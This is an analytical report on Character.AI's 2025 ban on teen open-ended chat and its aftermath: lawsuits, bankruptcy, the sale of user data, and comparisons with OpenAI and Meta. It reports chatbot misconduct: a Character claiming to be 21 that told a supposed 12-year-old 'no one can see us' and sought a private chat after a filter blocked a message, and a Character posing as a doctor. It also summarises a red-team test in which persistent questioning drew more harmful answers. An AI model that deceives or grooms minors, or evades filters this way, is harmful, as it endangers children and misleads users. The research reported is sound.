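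There is even less evidence about the pace of removal. Kim's experiment tested a warning, and Do and colleagues assign each event a single starting date. Neither study compares a shrinking daily cap with full access until a fixed date, or removal over four weeks with removal over three months. Torney's preference for slower weaning is plausible, but it rests on clinical common sense rather than measurements of chatbot users. Do and colleagues also pool the results for all 19 events, so their findings don't show how teenagers on Character.AI reacted, and they use public forum posts rather than diagnoses.

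Who ends the relationship may also matter. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 Reddit posts on losing or leaving AI companions from five forums, of which Character.AI's was by far the largest. Users who had chosen to leave showed more closure. Those who blamed the platform and thought the loss was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it, for example by moving their chat history to another service. The researchers call the ban on minors "much-needed" but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell".

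Character.AI's fixed date at least made clear that chat was ending. But teenagers could still access their old conversations and Characters, which may have comforted some and made it harder for others to accept that the relationship was over. It might have been better to let each teenager choose a last day within the four weeks and have a final conversation.

Many teenagers were not going to quit by choice, though, and some had tried and failed. The 15 posts about relapse describe people who deleted the app and reinstalled it when they felt low. A ban could help these teenagers most, provided the service recognised them as minors and they did not move to another service.

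### The cost of waiting

None of the critics quoted here asked for an overnight cutoff, but there is a serious argument for one. If open-ended chat is dangerous for teenagers, each extra week exposes them to more of it and gives their attachments more time to deepen. Nobody would take four weeks to withdraw a toy known to be a choking hazard. The Texas families had asked the court for a nearly immediate stop.

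This argument is strongest for sexual or violent content, where one conversation can do harm and a child gains nothing from seeing more of it. It is weaker for dependence, because stopping abruptly can itself harm a dependent child, whereas taking away a toy doesn't make it more dangerous.

The two risks also fall on different teenagers. A 13-year-old who opened an account on 30 October had no attachment to a chatbot, so the argument for gradual removal was no reason to let that child start chatting. Much the same is true of someone who used the service for a few minutes a week. The company could have closed open-ended chat to new and occasional users immediately and reduced the heaviest users' access gradually, under supervision, with stricter filters and an offer of clinical help.

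The uniform daily cap did almost the opposite. At first it didn't affect occasional users, but it cut the heaviest users' chat time the most as soon as the four weeks' notice began.

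## What happened after 25 November 2025?

When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to teenagers, it launched Stories, a guided format, as a replacement. By January 2026 a state was suing over gaps in the ban, and by October the company was bankrupt and looking for a buyer.

### Stories

A user picks two or three Characters, a genre and a premise, or lets the service generate the premise. The plot pauses from time to time for the user to decide what happens next. Users can replay a Story with different decisions and share the ending with friends. Graham Barlow, who tried the format for TechRadar, played a ready-made Story about a vampire princess working in a magical café. Each segment had an illustration, and he chose one of three actions at fixed points. He found this "a bit restrictive".

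The restriction separates Stories from open-ended chat. Users can't tell the vampire princess about a bad day at school, so it's harder to depend on her. Barlow wanted something between free chat and three options. That would probably make Stories more popular, but it would also bring back some of the open-ended chat the company had just removed.

Safety advocates called the new format an admission that the company's products had been "inherently unsafe for young users from the beginning", according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*. This criticizes the old chat more than Stories. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) objects more specifically to Stories, alleging that users under 18 can set up ones that depict explicit and romantic relationships and violence. If so, Stories reduces the risk of dependence but repeats the earlier failure to control content.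 Barlow's café scenario doesn't show whether the allegation is true, because he used a template and the complaint concerns scenarios that users set up themselves.

### Did minors stay out?

No published test of the ban seems to give all three of the date, the age the tester claimed and the result, and the closest one is older than it looks.

Markus Brinsa, who writes a blog about chatbot failures, reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a public filing in the bankruptcy case quotes a Character telling a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us". Brinsa says the Character was called Kai, gave his age as 21, and tried to move the supposed child to a "private chat" after a filter blocked a message. All of these details match a conversation in ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the September 2025 test that logged 669 harmful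 interactions. The test came before the ban, so it can't show whether the ban worked.

The test with the persona "Olivia" would be a poor test of the ban because it doesn't cover the harder case of a child who registers as an adult. Olivia told each Character that she was 12, but her account gave her age as 13. After 25 November, an account like hers should have lost chat without any age check, because its listed age was already under 18.

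In a complaint filed on 8 January 2026, Kentucky alleges that children could still "easily access" open-ended chat after the cutoff by using a false birthdate or other known workarounds, and that the restriction covered only those who reported being under 18. That conflicts with the company's description of its age model. The state makes this allegation in the complaint's introduction, but doesn't say there who tried the workarounds, when, or how long the accounts lasted. An account that gets through registration could still lose chat a week later, once the model has enough conversation to classify the user as a minor. A useful test would keep such accounts open for several weeks and count how many the model classified as minors.

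Press coverage of the bankruptcy reports 2.1 million minors' accounts, but that figure doesn't show what happened after the ban either. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces it to company records of American accounts created by 13 March 2025 with a declared age under 18. The figure counts accounts from before the ban, whether or not anyone still used them.

### Settlements and state action

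Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits in early 2026, but she does not give the terms. Those cases ended without a jury deciding whether the app's design was defective, the question Judge Conway's ruling had left open.

The settlements probably did not require the company to keep teenagers out of chat, because a group of state attorneys general, several of whom had investigated the company, still described the restriction as voluntary in October 2026.

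Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman sued the company and both founders, but not Google, for unfair and deceptive practices. The state also brought claims under its data protection law, alleging that the company lacked age gates, parental consent and identity checks. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the state is seeking damages and a court order changing the company's practices.

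Kentucky sued the company six weeks after the cutoff, so ending teen chat did not prevent a new lawsuit. Much of the complaint concerns what the company did before the cutoff, but Kentucky also treats the ban as too narrow because it removed one feature and left the others.

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a Character that had allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. A ban on minors would not solve this problem, because a Character posing as a doctor can also mislead adults.

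### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" over the previous year and said it would wind the service down if no suitable buyer came forward (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026).

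The clearest figures come from a declaration by Colin Adams, who was by then chief executive. 404 Media reported them first, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises them:

| Item | US dollars per month |
| --- | --- |
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about 7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about 2.5 million |
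| Subscriptions, best month | 2.8 million |
| All revenue, best month | 5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 million |

The monthly figures for 2026 are averages of the eight-month totals, $56.1 million and $19.7 million. Revenue from even the company's best month would not have covered an average month of computing in 2026, although by then it had moved to cheaper chips and begun adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. It had also added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. The company described the August loss as an improvement.

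Losing teenagers may not have added to Character.AI's losses. Adams wrote that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability", and the computing bill far exceeded revenue before the ban. By declared age, minors were under a tenth of users. As an illustration, if they had brought in a tenth of the revenue and caused a tenth of the computing costs, losing them would have reduced revenue by at most about $530,000 a month and computing costs by about $1 million a month at 2025 prices, making the losses slightly smaller.

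The real saving was probably lower, because some computing is used to develop models and doesn't fall when users leave. Teenagers may also have been worth more than their tenth of revenue, for example if they brought in friends or became paying adults later. And the age checks that locked out some adults could have driven away subscribers. Measuring these effects would require revenue by age for the months before and after November 2025, but the published figures aren't split by age.

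The lawsuits over minors more plausibly contributed to the bankruptcy than the minors' departure did. The company said its legal costs had helped cause the bankruptcy. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company also said its business would have been unsustainable even without those costs.

### What the states want from a buyer

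Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general sent the bankruptcy court a notice of the problems that any sale would have to address. They said they had tried to agree terms with the company before it went bankrupt, and failed. According to Bot Mutiny, their conditions for a buyer included

- age assurance that doesn't rely only on the birthdate a user gives,
- restrictions on minors' open-ended chat,
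- safeguards for users in crisis,
- the removal of Characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, and
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

The states argued against relying on the company's own ban because it covered only the minors whom the company correctly identified, users could get around it, and it did not apply to Stories. They also pointed out that a buyer could reverse the ban at any time. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) repeats that concern. The concern is strong because a buyer of a loss-making chat service would have an obvious reason to want more users.

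The notice could not bind a buyer by itself. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a 48-page draft contract for the assets outside Disney's bid included none of the states' nine conditions. The court could still add such terms in its order approving a sale.

### The sale

CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. Disney had demanded in 2025 that the company remove Disney characters. Character.AI put its app, models and user accounts into a separate package.

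The first bidder for that package was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed agreement didn't require the bidder to keep existing privacy protections. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, and the company identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

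By then the dispute was mostly about data. Teenagers could still reread their old conversations after the cutoff, so the company still held those conversations when it ran out of money. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) announced on 18 November that Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of users' data. Six days later, California's attorney general announced that a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations from the sale, and argued that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that state law requires.

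Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway, at a much higher price. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

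The company now says that no under-18 users' accounts or data will go to Smirks and Pangs. This meets one of the states' main demands, but only for users the company knows are minors. In October the states argued that a lot of children's data was probably filed under adult accounts, because the service lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. That data would still transfer unless the company's age model had since reclassified the accounts.

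The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards". The announcement doesn't say whether those standards include the ban on open-ended chat for teenagers. As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needs the court's approval. The hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

### Reminders, caps and bans

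Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes Character.AI as calling its steps "more conservative than our peers" when it announced the ban in 2025. OpenAI later chose much milder measures for teenagers. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT, announced on 18 August 2026, that suggests a break to teenagers who have been active for 90 minutes within three hours. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Quiet Hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable.

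Two imaginary teenagers show how a reminder differs from the other limits. One chats without stopping from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. The other chats for an hour before school, an hour in the afternoon and an hour at bedtime.

| Limit | Five hours without a break | Three separate hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reminder | Suggests a break at 5.30 p.m.; chat can continue | No reminder |
| Character.AI's first daily cap | Chat ends at 6 p.m. | No chat at bedtime |
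| Character.AI's ban | No open-ended chat | No open-ended chat |

The reminder targets long sessions and lets the teenager decide whether to stop. Quiet Hours could protect the second teenager's bedtime, but only if someone sets them. A cap limits total chat time for the day, however the teenager spreads it out.

Reminders and caps don't change what a chatbot says in the first ten minutes. For that, OpenAI relies on content safeguards and alerts to parents, which the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, tested in October 2026. According to Brinsa, researchers asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, suicide and self-harm from each of four accounts with a stated age of 13. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. When the first answer was safe, they pressed on for up to 20 minutes, which raised the total to 98. Only two of the four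 linked parent accounts received a warning. The questions were deliberately hard, so these numbers don't show what an ordinary teenager would see, and OpenAI objected that testers do not apply the method consistently across AI products.

Meta went further than OpenAI. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, but let them keep using its general assistant. Like Character.AI, it withdrew the companion format from teenagers instead of limiting their time with it.

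OpenAI had more to lose from a ban than Character.AI, since teenagers also use ChatGPT for schoolwork. Break reminders also require much less accurate age checks than a ban does. Both companies estimate users' ages and can treat someone as a minor regardless of the birthdate they gave. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager gets unnecessary break reminders and stricter content settings, while an adult misclassified by Character.AI loses access to open-ended chat, their main reason for using the service.
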